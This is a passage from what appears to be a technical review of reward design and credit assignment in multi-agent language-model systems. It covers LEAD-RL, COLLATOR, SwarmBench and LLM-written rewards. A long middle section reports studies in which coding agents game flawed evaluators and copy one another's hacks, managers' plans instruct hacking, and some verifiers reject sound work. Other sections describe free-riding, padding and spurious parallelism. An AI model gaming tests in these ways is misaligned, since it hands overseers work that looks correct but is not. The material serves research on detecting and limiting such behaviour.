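$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{main} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{sub,i}\right)$$

The attempt has T stages. In each stage, S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, and S_sub,i is the number that sub-agent i takes. A stage without sub-agents adds only the orchestrator's steps.

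Suppose the orchestrator takes 4 steps in total and sends out three sub-agents at once. The total work is the same in the first two rows of this table, but dividing it evenly saves 8 critical steps.

| Steps taken by each sub-agent | Total steps | Critical steps | Total divided by critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 and 18 | 34 | 22 | 1.55 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 34 | 14 | 2.43 |
| 10, 10, 10 and a useless 10 | 44 | 14 | 3.14 |

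Moonshot limits attempts by critical steps instead of total steps, which gives the orchestrator a reason to delegate even without a bonus. Under a limit of 20, a single agent can do only 20 steps of work, while three evenly loaded sub-agents and their orchestrator can do 34 without exceeding it. The uneven division would exceed the limit.

In the last row, a fourth sub-agent that does nothing useful leaves the number of critical steps unchanged, so a limit on critical steps doesn't discourage this waste, even though the extra computation costs money. The ratio in the last column, a common measure of speedup, rises from 2.43 to 3.14 although the attempt isn't any faster. A reward based on that ratio would encourage the spurious parallelism that Moonshot wanted to prevent.

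### Training both levels

Frozen sub-agents can't learn to search better or to write clearer reports. If the developer later uses the trained model for both roles, the orchestrator also has to work with sub-agents it didn't train with. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the orchestrator and sub-agents together with a method called LEAD-RL, in which a single model plays both roles under different instructions.

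The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It includes no bonus for creating sub-agents, finishing subtasks or saving steps. The system attempts each question four times and compares the attempts with one another:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

R_j is the reward for attempt j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the four attempts are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts have an advantage A of about +1 and the wrong ones about −1. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to act the same way again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

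The orchestrator learns directly from A. Rewarding every sub-agent with A too would bring back the problem that Moonshot avoided by freezing them. A misleading report would gain credit whenever the orchestrator found the right answer despite it, and an excellent report would lose credit whenever the orchestrator ignored it.

LEAD-RL uses another language model as a judge, which labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. The label decides how much of the advantage reaches the sub-agent:

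$$g(A) = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if the report is helpful} \\ A & \text{if it is neutral} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it is harmful} \end{cases}$$

| Report | Correct attempt, A = +1 | Wrong attempt, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The rule can only remove credit or blame, not add it. A helpful report in a wrong attempt gets 0 instead of +1, so the sub-agent avoids a penalty but doesn't learn to write more reports like it. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and no agent learns from the question, however good the reports were.

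The method then divides each sub-agent's credit by the number of sub-agents in the attempt with nonzero credit, so creating more sub-agents doesn't increase their combined influence on training. It also multiplies the credit by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training.

In Wu and colleagues' example of a delegated search, the question describes an unnamed cricket match and asks how many extras (runs not scored off the bat) it contained. The orchestrator picked five possible matches and gave each to a sub-agent with the same checklist. Four of the reports ruled out their match. Under the judge's instructions, such a report is helpful if its evidence is sound, even though it doesn't contain the answer. A report that gives the right answer without evidence is only neutral, as is one that admits a search found nothing. A report is harmful only if it makes a seriously misleading claim.

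#### What the joint training gained

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the same model on BrowseComp, all of which delegated in the same way. The first version in the table learned by imitating examples, and the other three started from that version and were trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Correct answers, % | Helpful reports, % | Harmful reports, % | Critical steps per question |
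|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 | 403.37 |
| Then reinforcement learning for the orchestrator only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 | 421.76 |
| Then reinforcement learning for both levels, same credit for all | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 | 323.30 |
| Then LEAD-RL | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 | 244.22 |

LEAD-RL scored 2.49 points higher than joint training without the judge and needed 24.5% fewer critical steps, although it wasn't rewarded for saving steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports leave fewer mistakes for the orchestrator to fix by searching again, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

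The improvement over the starting point was only 0.99 points, because the other two kinds of reinforcement learning made the model less accurate. The original model scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% when it could delegate, so it gained nothing from sub-agents. Most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised the delegating version's score to 72.5%. After both stages of training, the model scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with sub-agents. Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in the comparison, gained 9.1 points from delegating without any of this training, so a model doesn't always need special training to benefit from sub-agents.

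The second row resembles Moonshot's approach, since only the orchestrator learned, but it isn't a fair test of that approach because Moonshot also used bonuses, a limit on critical steps and tasks chosen to encourage delegation. The comparison does show that freezing the sub-agents isn't enough to make training succeed.

The reduction in steps may not last if training continues. After about 50 updates, LEAD-RL's critical steps began to rise faster without a lasting improvement in correct answers. Wu and colleagues therefore advise choosing a version of the model by both its accuracy and its number of critical steps, instead of taking the last one.

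### Relying on a judge

The judge in LEAD-RL receives the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and extracts from the sub-agent's tool outputs. It doesn't receive the orchestrator's final answer or any indication of whether it was correct, so the team's success can't influence the label. If the judge reports confidence below 0.8 in a "helpful" or "harmful" label, the label becomes neutral and the sub-agent gets the team's advantage.

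These precautions limit the damage from a wrong label, but sub-agents still benefit from looking helpful, because a report labelled helpful escapes the penalty when the attempt fails. If well-written but misleading reports often fool the judge, training will favour them over plainly uncertain ones, which get a neutral label and share the penalty. The judge can't run new searches to check a claim, and it sees at most 8,000 characters of evidence from each sub-agent.

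The judge's labels also can't confirm that the reports improved, because the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labelled the reports and graded the answers in both training and testing. Part of the rise in helpful reports, from 21.15% to 31.52%, could come from the sub-agents learning to write reports that this model is more likely to label helpful. The accuracy figures are more trustworthy because the grader only compares each answer with a known correct one. Repeating the labelling with a different judge, or with people, would show how much of the improvement in the reports is real.

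The judge labels a report by whether it could help with the question, even if the orchestrator didn't use it, so the label doesn't measure what the report contributed. The judge needs the correct answer to do this, so the method in this form suits questions with known answers better than open-ended work, such as writing a report.

### Changing one part of the plan

Assigning credit for the orchestrator's own decisions is a different problem. Zhang points out that if an orchestrator creates a sub-agent and the attempt succeeds, the success doesn't show whether the sub-agent was needed. Finding out requires a second attempt in which the orchestrator decides differently.

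Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, run such comparisons. Their orchestrator writes a complete plan before any work starts. For each agent, the plan sets out its duties, how powerful a model it uses, and which other agents' results it receives. During training, the method changes one entry in one of three ways:

- It removes one agent's access to another's result.
- It replaces an agent's specific duties with a generic description of its role.
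- It moves an agent to the next weaker model.

The system then carries out both plans and compares their rewards:

$$\Delta R = R(\text{original plan}) - R(\text{changed plan})$$

This is a difference reward in which the changed entry serves as the default action. If the original plan receives a reward of 1.2 and the version with a weaker model receives 1.3, then ΔR is −0.1, and training makes the orchestrator more likely to choose the weaker model in that entry. The adjustment applies only to the words of the changed entry, and the method ignores very small differences. The whole plan also receives credit for its overall reward, as in ordinary training.

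COLLATOR's overall reward depends on whether the answer is correct, with a bonus for using few *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models process, and a penalty for complicated plans. A change can therefore earn credit for using fewer tokens or simplifying the plan, even if it doesn't improve the answer. LEAD-RL's reward doesn't account for token use or plan complexity.

The table compares training on the whole plan's reward with training that adds these one-entry comparisons. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the other two benchmarks contain mathematics problems.

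| Test | Whole plan only, % correct | With comparisons, % correct | Gain in points | Fewer tokens used by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.08 | 84.32 | 1.24 | 15.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.40 | 94.32 | 0.92 | 10.2% |
| AQuA | 85.43 | 86.22 | 0.79 | 31.7% |

The savings are substantial, but accuracy improves only slightly. Most of the improvement in accuracy came earlier, when reinforcement learning on the whole plan added between 5.90 and 11.75 points to what the orchestrator had achieved by learning from examples. The comparisons require extra runs during training, though the system can reuse the results of any agents that the change doesn't affect.

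Like the two robots that scanned the same shelf, two agents that pass on the same fact earn no credit for it, even though the plan needs one of them. None of the three changes removes an agent altogether, so the comparisons don't answer Zhang's question about creating sub-agents. The choice of how many agents to create still gets credit only through the reward for the whole plan. The tests also use fairly short problems, and a second run would take far more computation on a search with hundreds of steps.

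### Parallel work that doesn't save time

An orchestrator can keep many sub-agents busy without finishing much sooner. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SwarmBench* with 400 problems of eight kinds, including finding the cause of a software failure, exploring an unknown map and writing a survey article. They tested ten models as orchestrators and gave each the same set of models to use as sub-agents.

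Gao and colleagues recorded the average number of sub-agents running at once and the *parallelism gain*, which is the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 had the most sub-agents running at once, as one might expect from a model trained with a bonus for creating them. But its gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate number of sub-agents. They attribute the differences to how well an orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work.

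The gain, like the ratio of total to critical steps, compares a swarm's work with the same work done in sequence, so useless sub-agents can raise it. It doesn't show whether the swarm was faster than a single agent that did only the necessary work.

Kimi K2.5 also averaged only 32.81 across the eight kinds of problem, against 50.49 for GPT-5.4, the best orchestrator. This doesn't show that Moonshot's training failed, because the benchmark differs from the setup Moonshot used. Moonshot trained its model to choose between working alone and delegating, whereas the benchmark's orchestrator can't use tools, answer by itself or see the whole task. The sub-agents were also other companies' models instead of copies of Kimi. The result suggests that skill at delegating may not carry over well from one setup to another.

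Gao and colleagues also had a language model score how well the orchestrators divided the task, assigned its parts and combined the sub-agents' results. Combining the results consistently scored lowest, and neither of Moonshot's bonuses directly rewards that step. If an orchestrator creates ten sub-agents and all ten finish, it can earn both bonuses in full even if its answer leaves out half of what they found, and only the task reward would reflect the omission.

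Some of these skills can improve without further training. Gao and colleagues collected notes from earlier runs on the benchmark, such as ways to divide a task and the strengths of each sub-agent, and added them to GPT-5.4's instructions. The model's scores on four kinds of problem rose by 0.25 to 6.46 points. Removing the notes about sub-agents' strengths lowered the scores more than removing either of the other two kinds of notes.

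### A failure for each reward

Zhang sorts the rewards for teams of language models into eight families. One is a shared reward for the final result. Others reward individual agents, particular roles, reasoning steps, tool use, or messages that a judge or debate approves. *Orchestration rewards*, such as Moonshot's two bonuses, depend on how the team is organised. Larger systems usually use the last family, which combines several of the others with weights that designers still set by hand.

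Each family has characteristic failures. Zhang describes five that recur in research on these teams.

| Failure | Reward that encourages it | What the agents do | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious parallelism | Orchestration reward | Create sub-agents that do no useful work | Reward finished subtasks and count critical steps |
| Free-riding | Shared reward | Leave the work to a teammate | Estimate each agent's contribution |
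| Padding | Scores for messages | Write longer messages or more of them | Reward how a debate ends, not its length |
| Tool spam | Reward for successful tool calls | Make many unnecessary calls | Pay for a call only if it helps the task |
| Verifier collusion | Approval from a language-model judge | Drift together with a judge from the same model family until its scores mean little | Train the judge against a formal check, such as a proof checker |

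LEAD-RL reduces the last risk by using a judge from a different family than the models it trains, although agents can still learn to exploit any weaknesses the judge has. Adding rewards for steps, tools and messages gives agents more frequent feedback, but also more ways to earn reward without doing the task. Zhang suspects this is why reported gains are often smaller for systems with many extra rewards, but notes that the systems were evaluated on different tests and can't be compared directly.

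Free-riding, the language-model version of the lazy-agent problem, can arise from the training formula as well as from the shared reward. In the two-role design from *ReMA* (2025), a planning agent gives instructions and a reasoning agent carries them out. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* found that after training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or copied the planner's words. This happened even though the agents take turns and each has to build on what the other wrote, which might be expected to make an idle agent easy to notice. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0 before training and 74.4 after.

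Part of the cause was a step that divides each attempt's influence by its number of turns, to stop long exchanges from dominating training. Suppose two correct attempts start the same way, but one takes 2 turns and the other 4. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Early in training, exchanges tended to be shorter when the reasoning agent was idle, so its blank outputs got more reinforcement per turn than real work did.

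By the paper's own formula, short attempts that fail should get a harsher penalty, because the same division gives every turn more weight. The paper says the penalty is milder. The bias towards idleness must therefore come from attempts that succeed, which are common when the planner can solve many of the problems alone.

Telling the reasoning agent not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6. A larger set of changes raised it to 78.4. With these changes, the method stops dividing by the number of turns, gives credit to steps that influence what comes next, and rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when starting again helps. The method estimates a step's influence by removing it from the record and measuring how much the probability of the next step changes. A blank step has little influence and earns little credit. But a confident mistake can influence the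 next step as much as a correct calculation, so the method still needs the final-answer reward to distinguish them.

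## How reward hacking passes from agent to agent

Cheating rates for single agents describe a team accurately only if agents don't pick up one another's habits. But agents in a team read one another's code, notes and plans, so they can copy one agent's way of gaming a test. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested how far such strategies spread.

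### Copying a teammate's solutions

To produce agents that reward hack, Hu and colleagues first trained small open-weight language models on about 47,000 invented documents containing facts about how automatic tests check code. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming problems, with most of the reward coming from an evaluator that had known weaknesses. The documents described exploiting such weaknesses as misbehaviour, but the agents still learned to submit work that passed the evaluator without solving the task.

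Two of these agents served as *sources*, and fourteen other models without this training served as *targets*. Each target read 3, 5 or 10 of a source's passing submissions and then wrote a program for a different task. The target's instructions described the submissions as earlier team solutions that had passed the automatic tests.

A target's submission counted as a hack only if it passed the flawed evaluator, failed a stricter one, and contained code that matched a known exploit. Hu and colleagues checked 400 of the flagged submissions by hand, and all were hacks. The rule can still miss hacks that use unknown exploits, so the true rates may be higher.

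With ten examples from one source, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were hacks, compared with 17.4% of Claude Opus 5's and 0.4% of GPT-5.5's.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses to cheat. A weak model may copy the exploit incorrectly, so its submission fails even the flawed evaluator and doesn't count as a hack. A strong model may not need to cheat because it can solve the task. GPT-5.5 had a low rate even though it was able to hack. When Hu and colleagues gave it the test results after a failed first attempt and let it revise its program for up to eight rounds, it produced a hack on 24.9% of those tasks, which a test limited to first attempts would miss.

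*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that adding a single accepted cheat to a team's shared record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's work and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. The cheat's success therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it.

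### Growth and decay along a chain

Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in a chain, where each one learned from the passing submissions of the agent before it. The source supplied examples only to the first target. Whether hacks then become more or less common depends on the *propagation factor*:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here k is the number of examples each agent reads, θ₁ is the probability that it hacks when exactly one of them is a hack, and u₀ is the probability that it passes when none are hacks. While hacks are rare, each link in the chain multiplies their share of the passing work by about 𝓡, so the share grows if 𝓡 is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

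Suppose 1% of passing submissions are hacks, and each agent reads five passing submissions before an attempt. It sees a hack before about 5% of attempts. If it copies the hack a tenth of the time, about 0.5% of all attempts are hacks. On easy tasks, where 80% of attempts pass honestly, hacks make up about 0.5/80, or 0.6%, of the agent's passing submissions, so they become rarer from one agent to the next. On hard tasks, where only 25% pass honestly, the share doubles to about 0.5/25, or 2%. The share grows on hard tasks because fewer honest passes dilute the hacks, even though the agent copies them at the same rate.

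The chains behaved much as this predicts. On the full set of tasks, 𝓡 was below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and hacks faded. On tasks the model solved at most half the time, 𝓡 was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example included comments justifying the exploit, and below 1 when it did not. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, and hacking rose sharply between the second and third agents.

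By the sixth agent, the work had become more likely to spread reward hacking than the original source's work. In a test where agents shared a memory of past submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked 13.0% of the time alongside the original source and 38.7% alongside the sixth agent.

In another test, Hu and colleagues diluted the hacks by adding honest solutions to the pool of candidate examples. The formula predicted that hacking would stop growing once honest solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacking grew when none were added, persisted at a 36% share, and declined at 53% and 69%.

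The formula assumes that agents respond to hacked examples in the same way all along the chain, but their changing justifications show that they don't. It also describes only the early stage, so hacks that would die out when rare might still spread if they were already common. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar comparison with epidemics but adds recovery, in which an agent notices that it is breaking a rule and stops.

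### Down through plans and up through track records

In a hierarchy, the source might be a manager. Hu and colleagues tested this case by asking the two sources, which had trained only as coders, to write plans for other models to carry out. About 72% of one source's plans and 31% of the other's included instructions for the coder to hack. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which four of the coders produced at least one hack when they worked from the first source's plans.

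| Coder | One attempt | Repeated attempts, same plan | Repeated attempts, revised plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

With plans from an ordinary model, none of the coders in the study had a hacking rate above 1%. Nearly all of this source's hacking plans were explicit about bypassing the tests, so the coders didn't have to be fooled. The coders had instructions to implement the plan and to write correct solutions, which conflicted when the plan involved hacking.

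Models that resist hacked examples may still follow a hacking plan. When Llama 3.3 70B learned from ten examples and test results, it hacked on only 1.3% of the tasks it had first failed, but it hacked on 40.9% of all tasks when the planner kept revising its plan. Claude Opus 5 hacked on 44.4% in the first setting and 2.0% in the second. The two settings count different sets of tasks and allow different numbers of attempts, but these differences probably don't explain so large a reversal. A worker therefore needs testing with bad instructions as well as bad examples.

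A hacking worker can also influence its manager's choices. In another experiment, an orchestrator assigned each task to one of four coders, of which three were clean and one was a source of hacking. It could see the coders' earlier submissions and how often each had passed the flawed evaluator. Several orchestrators chose the source more often than they chose a clean version of the same model in its place. They also did so when they weren't told the coders' size or cost.

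These orchestrators relied on a track record that hacking had inflated. Unlike Moonshot's, they did not write hacks themselves or learn from a reward. By contrast, the robot that stopped behind shelf 12 made its manager undervalue a good order. When an orchestrator sends more work to the hacking agent, it also gives that agent's teammates more hacked examples to read.

Multi-agent systems often finish by combining several agents' solutions into one. When only a reward-hacking agent's solution had passed and Claude Opus 4.7 combined the solutions, the final version was a hack in up to 42.7% of cases, depending on the hacking agent. The rate was below 10% with most other models, and below 1% with every model if an honest agent's solution had also passed. Hacks are therefore most likely to survive on tasks that the honest agents can't solve.

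### What review achieves

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review on coders that worked from hacking plans. In one, each coder had to check whether its own program really solved the task and rewrite it if not. Hacking fell for every coder tested, but most still produced some hacks.

A separate *verifier*, a model that accepts or rejects each submission, blocked most hacks. Most verifiers let more hacks through when told that the submission had passed all its tests. When rejected work went back to the planner and coder for another try, every verifier reduced the number of hacks the team delivered, several to zero or nearly zero. But the strictest verifiers also rejected some sound solutions, which Hu and colleagues confirmed by examining the solutions by hand.

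Refusing sound work wastes effort, and it can also help hacks spread. If a verifier screens what agents pass along a chain, the propagation factor becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{gate} = \mathcal{R}\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

where a_H is the share of hacks it accepts and a_N is the share of other passing submissions it accepts. Take the factor of 3.40 from the hard tasks. A verifier that accepts 10% of hacks and 90% of other work lowers it to 0.38, so hacks die out. If it accepts the same 10% of hacks but only 30% of other work, the factor is 1.13 and hacks still spread, because the verifier has removed most of the honest work that would have diluted them.

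Earlier work also supports using a model as a reviewer. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was very good at recognising clear-cut hacks in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little. In addition to review, Hu and colleagues recommend checking final submissions with an evaluator that doesn't share the training evaluator's weaknesses.

### Outside the constructed setting

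The experiment used purpose-built source agents. Agents that had only read the documents or only gone through reinforcement learning rarely passed the evaluator, and no target that learned from them hacked more than 2.1% of the time. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a hacking agent joins a team, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

Other evidence suggests that reward hacking can start from a simpler source. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, telling agents how the team's work was accepted was enough to produce the first cheat. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation shared what they had found with one another during a real incident in July 2026.

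All of Hu and colleagues' tasks were Python problems, and their definition of a hack covers only three weaknesses in one kind of automatic test. They did not study long projects in which hacked code might stay in use for months. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) offers some evidence from outside programming. In repeated three-player games that set private gain against the common good, ordinary agents became more antisocial through interaction alone, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

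Newer models have replaced most of the targets. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each did so 4.1% of the time. These low rates are encouraging, but they don't show how the models would respond to a teammate's hacks. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no hacks from an ordinary planner's plans, yet it copied one source's examples in most of its submissions.

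### Teams in which nobody checks

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone, even when none of them has learned to cheat. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

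No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 went home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient. The builders therefore had to choose between missing sepsis cases and overspending. Teams gave up more safety than single agents did, catching a share of cases that was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview but only about 1 point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

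On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder looked after its own part, so teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they knew. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, a reduction of 84%. On the news task, the reduction was only 16% and wasn't statistically significant. The behaviours weren't assigned at random, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

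The table shows how much higher the safety score was than for an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

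The safety lead could change any coder's files. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Unlike the lead, the specification barely changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Having both the lead and the specification was the most reliable arrangement. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also brought teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents above the single-agent score. All these results come from Claude models.

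Peer review had reduced hacking in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but it did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This is probably because a reviewer can find a hack in a single submission, whereas a program that misses too many patients may consist of parts that each look acceptable. To tell copying from neglect, an engineer can remove all hacked submissions and plans from what the agents read, then run the team again. Copying should become much rarer, but neglect will continue because it doesn't depend on a bad example.

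## Rewards and subtasks written by language models

In most of the systems so far, a person wrote the reward, and many of the failures began because that person left something out or chose a poor value for part of the reward. A language model can now write the reward as program code, test it by training agents on it, and revise it. In some systems, the model also writes the subtasks.

### How the search works

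Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that much later work starts from. It has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4, reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A new policy trains on each of them.
3. A fixed measure of the task, such as the success rate, scores each trained policy.
4. The model receives the best reward function, its score, and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revisions.

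After five rounds, the search returns the reward function with the highest score. In symbols, it looks for

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(A(R))$$

where A(R) is the policy that comes out of training on reward R, and F is the task measure. One search trains up to 80 policies.

The record in step 4 helps the model work out what to change. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for approaching its shelf and for driving smoothly. If the smoothness reward stays at its maximum throughout training but the robot never delivers anything, the robot may be standing still, so the model should reduce that reward. When Ma and colleagues removed the record and supplied only the task score, the average result on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

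Eureka's reward functions matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. The often-quoted figure of 83% is this share, so it includes ties. Eureka trained one agent at a time, so it did not have to divide credit among teammates.

### The case that hand-made rewards are obsolete

Su and colleagues argued in January 2026 that designing rewards by hand is "approaching obsolescence" for teams of agents. They expect people to state objectives in ordinary language and leave the numerical rewards to a language model. They cite three pieces of evidence, each of which supports a narrower claim than theirs.

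Proponents cite Eureka as evidence that a language model can write rewards as well as an expert, given only the environment's code and a task description. But Eureka's search also needs F, a measure of success that the benchmarks' designers wrote. Eureka therefore replaces the person who writes the intermediate rewards, though someone still has to decide how to measure success.

Their evidence that rewards can adapt without human help is CARD, a method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested on robot arms in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. CARD checks a revised reward before training with it, by computing the average reward per step that the new code would give to recordings of successful and failed attempts. Suppose a success takes 10 steps and collects 8 points, while a failure takes 50 steps and collects 20. The failure has the higher total,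 but the success has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.4, so the reward passes.

This check is simple arithmetic, although Su and colleagues describe it as a language model judging the behaviour. It works only because the simulator records which attempts succeeded. CARD did about as well as expert rewards or better on 10 of 12 tasks, but all 12 had a single learner. It also revises the reward between training runs, which is easier than adjusting it for a team whose members are all still changing.

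The third piece of evidence is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Its rewards were fixed rules for whether the answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Su and colleagues treat the model as a success for objectives stated in language, but it better supports simple rewards that people write and can verify. They acknowledge that the example concerns training language models, not teams.

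They also argue more generally that language preserves more of what people want. An instruction such as "collaborate efficiently" lets a model draw on what it has learned about teamwork, and a warehouse manager who can't read code can still read the instruction. But Su and colleagues point out that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of one another's way or actively helping. The model has to choose one meaning when it writes the reward code that the agents learn from, and a manager who approves the instruction hasn't checked which one it chose.

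The largest gap, which they concede, is that direct demonstrations with several agents "remain limited". Their paper proposes five experiments but doesn't report running any of them. In earlier attempts, *LERO* (2025) used model-written rewards to improve credit assignment, and *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) evolved reward code for vehicles driving in a convoy. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a review, names LAMARL as one of the few such systems that researchers have tried on physical robots. LAMARL's task was to have a group of robots form a shape.

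### A reward search for two cooks

Urgun and Gungor supplied a more direct test in March 2026. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and the team earns 20 points for each soup it delivers. The language model writes a program that gives each cook its own extra reward, and cook i trains on

$$\tilde r_i = r_{task} + \lambda\, r_i$$

where r_i is the program's output for that cook and λ is a fixed weight. The search has two rounds of four candidates, each of which trains a new pair of cooks with MAPPO. Only the task reward decides which candidate wins, so a program can't win by paying out large bonuses.

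The table shows the average task reward per episode.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Task reward alone | Best of round 1 | Best of round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Cooks get in each other's way | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | Cooks must hand items across a counter | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks can block a circular corridor | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is close to different things | 231 | 322 | 381 |

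The gains were proportionally largest in Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring, where cooks rewarded only for deliveries rarely made any and so had little reward to learn from.

#### Three diagnostics

Between rounds, the model also receives three numbers that describe how the cooks interact. *Payoff imbalance* compares S₁ and S₂, the total extra reward that each cook collects, with later rewards discounted:

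$$\Delta = \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

If one cook collects 30 and the other 10, the imbalance is 20/40, or 0.5. It is 0 when they collect the same amount and 1 when one cook collects everything.

*Incentive alignment* is the correlation between the two cooks' extra rewards from step to step. It is near +1 if the rewards rise and fall together and negative if one cook tends to gain when the other loses.

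*Action coupling* measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's:

$$NMI = \frac{I(A_1; A_2)}{\sqrt{H(A_1)\,H(A_2)}}$$

H is the entropy of a cook's actions, which measures how varied they are, and I is the information that the two cooks' actions share. The result is 0 if the cooks act independently and 1 if each one's action determines the other's.

Action coupling rose in all four kitchens as the search went on, and alignment rose in three. Payoff imbalance fell in Forced Coordination, where both cooks must take part in each handover.

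These numbers can be misleading as measures of teamwork. A program that gives both cooks the same bonus whenever either does something useful has an imbalance of 0 and an alignment of 1, but neither cook can tell from the bonus which of them earned it. Two cooks who meet in a corridor and keep sidestepping left and right in time with each other have an action coupling of 1 but deliver no soup. The diagnostics therefore work better as hints for the next revision than as targets, and Urgun and Gungor use them as hints. They didn't run the search without the diagnostics, so it isn't clear how much the hints helped.

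#### Weak points in the comparison

The baseline cooks learned from the task reward alone. Almost any sensible bonus for filling a pot might have beaten that, so the experiment can't show whether the model writes better rewards than a person would. The reported spread measures variation across episodes, not across training runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from picking the best of eight runs. The experiment also used only two agents.

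The baseline's reported average of 0.15 deliveries in Coordination Ring is probably a misprint. At 20 points per delivery, it would give a task reward of only 3, not the reported 13. An average of 0.65 would fit both that reward and the nearly twelvefold increase in deliveries, to 7.65, that the paper reports.

### Competing with rewards that people wrote

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) made the missing comparison in October, using a baseline that includes the extra rewards that come with each benchmark, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot. The search is also harder, because a language model develops one reward program on three scenarios, and new teams then train with the same program in scenarios the model could not access during the search.

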